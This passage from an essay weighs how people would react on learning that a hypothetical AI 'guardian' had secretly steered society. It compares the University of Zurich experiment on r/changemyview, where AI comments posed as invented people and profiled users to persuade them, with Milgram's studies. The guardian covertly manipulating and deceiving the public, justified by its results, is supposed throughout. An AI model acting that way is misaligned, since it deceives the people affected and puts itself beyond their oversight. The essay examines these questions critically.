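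Stockholm gives people another reason to end the guardian's influence before they vote, since they could then see what the world is like without it. They could also look separately at approval of interventions that plainly failed. If it rose after the revelation as much as approval of the successful ones, people would mostly be coming to terms with what had happened. If only approval of the successes rose, they would be learning from the record.

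Stockholm's drivers could also judge the charge as it happened, because it was public from the start, newspapers argued about it throughout, and anyone could count the cars. People under the guardian could not watch an intervention begin, so they would have to learn about its effects from old records.

### The Reddit experiment

The clearest recent case of disclosed AI influence went much worse than a guardian might hope from the evidence so far, none of which suggests much anger.

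On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Someone whose view changes awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some, an AI model first used the earlier posts of the person it was answering to guess their age, sex and politics. The comments received more than 100 deltas, and a draft of the results put their success rate at several times that of human commenters.

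The researchers used the same arguments as the guardian. They told the forum's moderators in March 2025 that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it, since others might use the same methods for worse ends. They had always meant to reveal the experiment afterwards.

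The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members in April. Many members were furious. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university had at first given the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to stop publication, saying the study had produced important insights and carried little risk. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

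The members objected that strangers had experimented on them without asking and had lied about things like rape to do it, a complaint that a good result would not have answered. Their anger had little to do with the quality of the arguments, which had impressed some of them enough to earn deltas.

These reactions come from people who chose to comment, which the angriest people are usually the most likely to do. Nobody seems to have surveyed the members as a whole, or asked those who awarded deltas whether they went back to their old opinions. The researchers also had much less to justify their deception than the guardian, which could claim to have prevented a nuclear war. People might forgive a rescuer for a deception they would not forgive from a research team.

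The protest succeeded because the members could appeal to institutions that the Zurich team did not control. Moderators could complain to a university, a company could threaten to sue, and journalists with no connection to the experiment could report it. The team controlled only its own comments. By year 25, no newspaper or official would be as independent of the guardian as these institutions were of the team.

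Milgram's volunteers were much more forgiving than Reddit's users, but the two cases are hard to compare. Milgram's subjects had volunteered and been paid, attitudes to research were different in 1962, and a private questionnaire draws in people who would never post on a forum. The two groups also learned of the deception differently. Reddit's users heard from moderators who were on their side, and they could read one another's reactions before deciding what they thought. Milgram broke the news himself, as the guardian plans to, and his volunteers read his account and his reasons alone at home.
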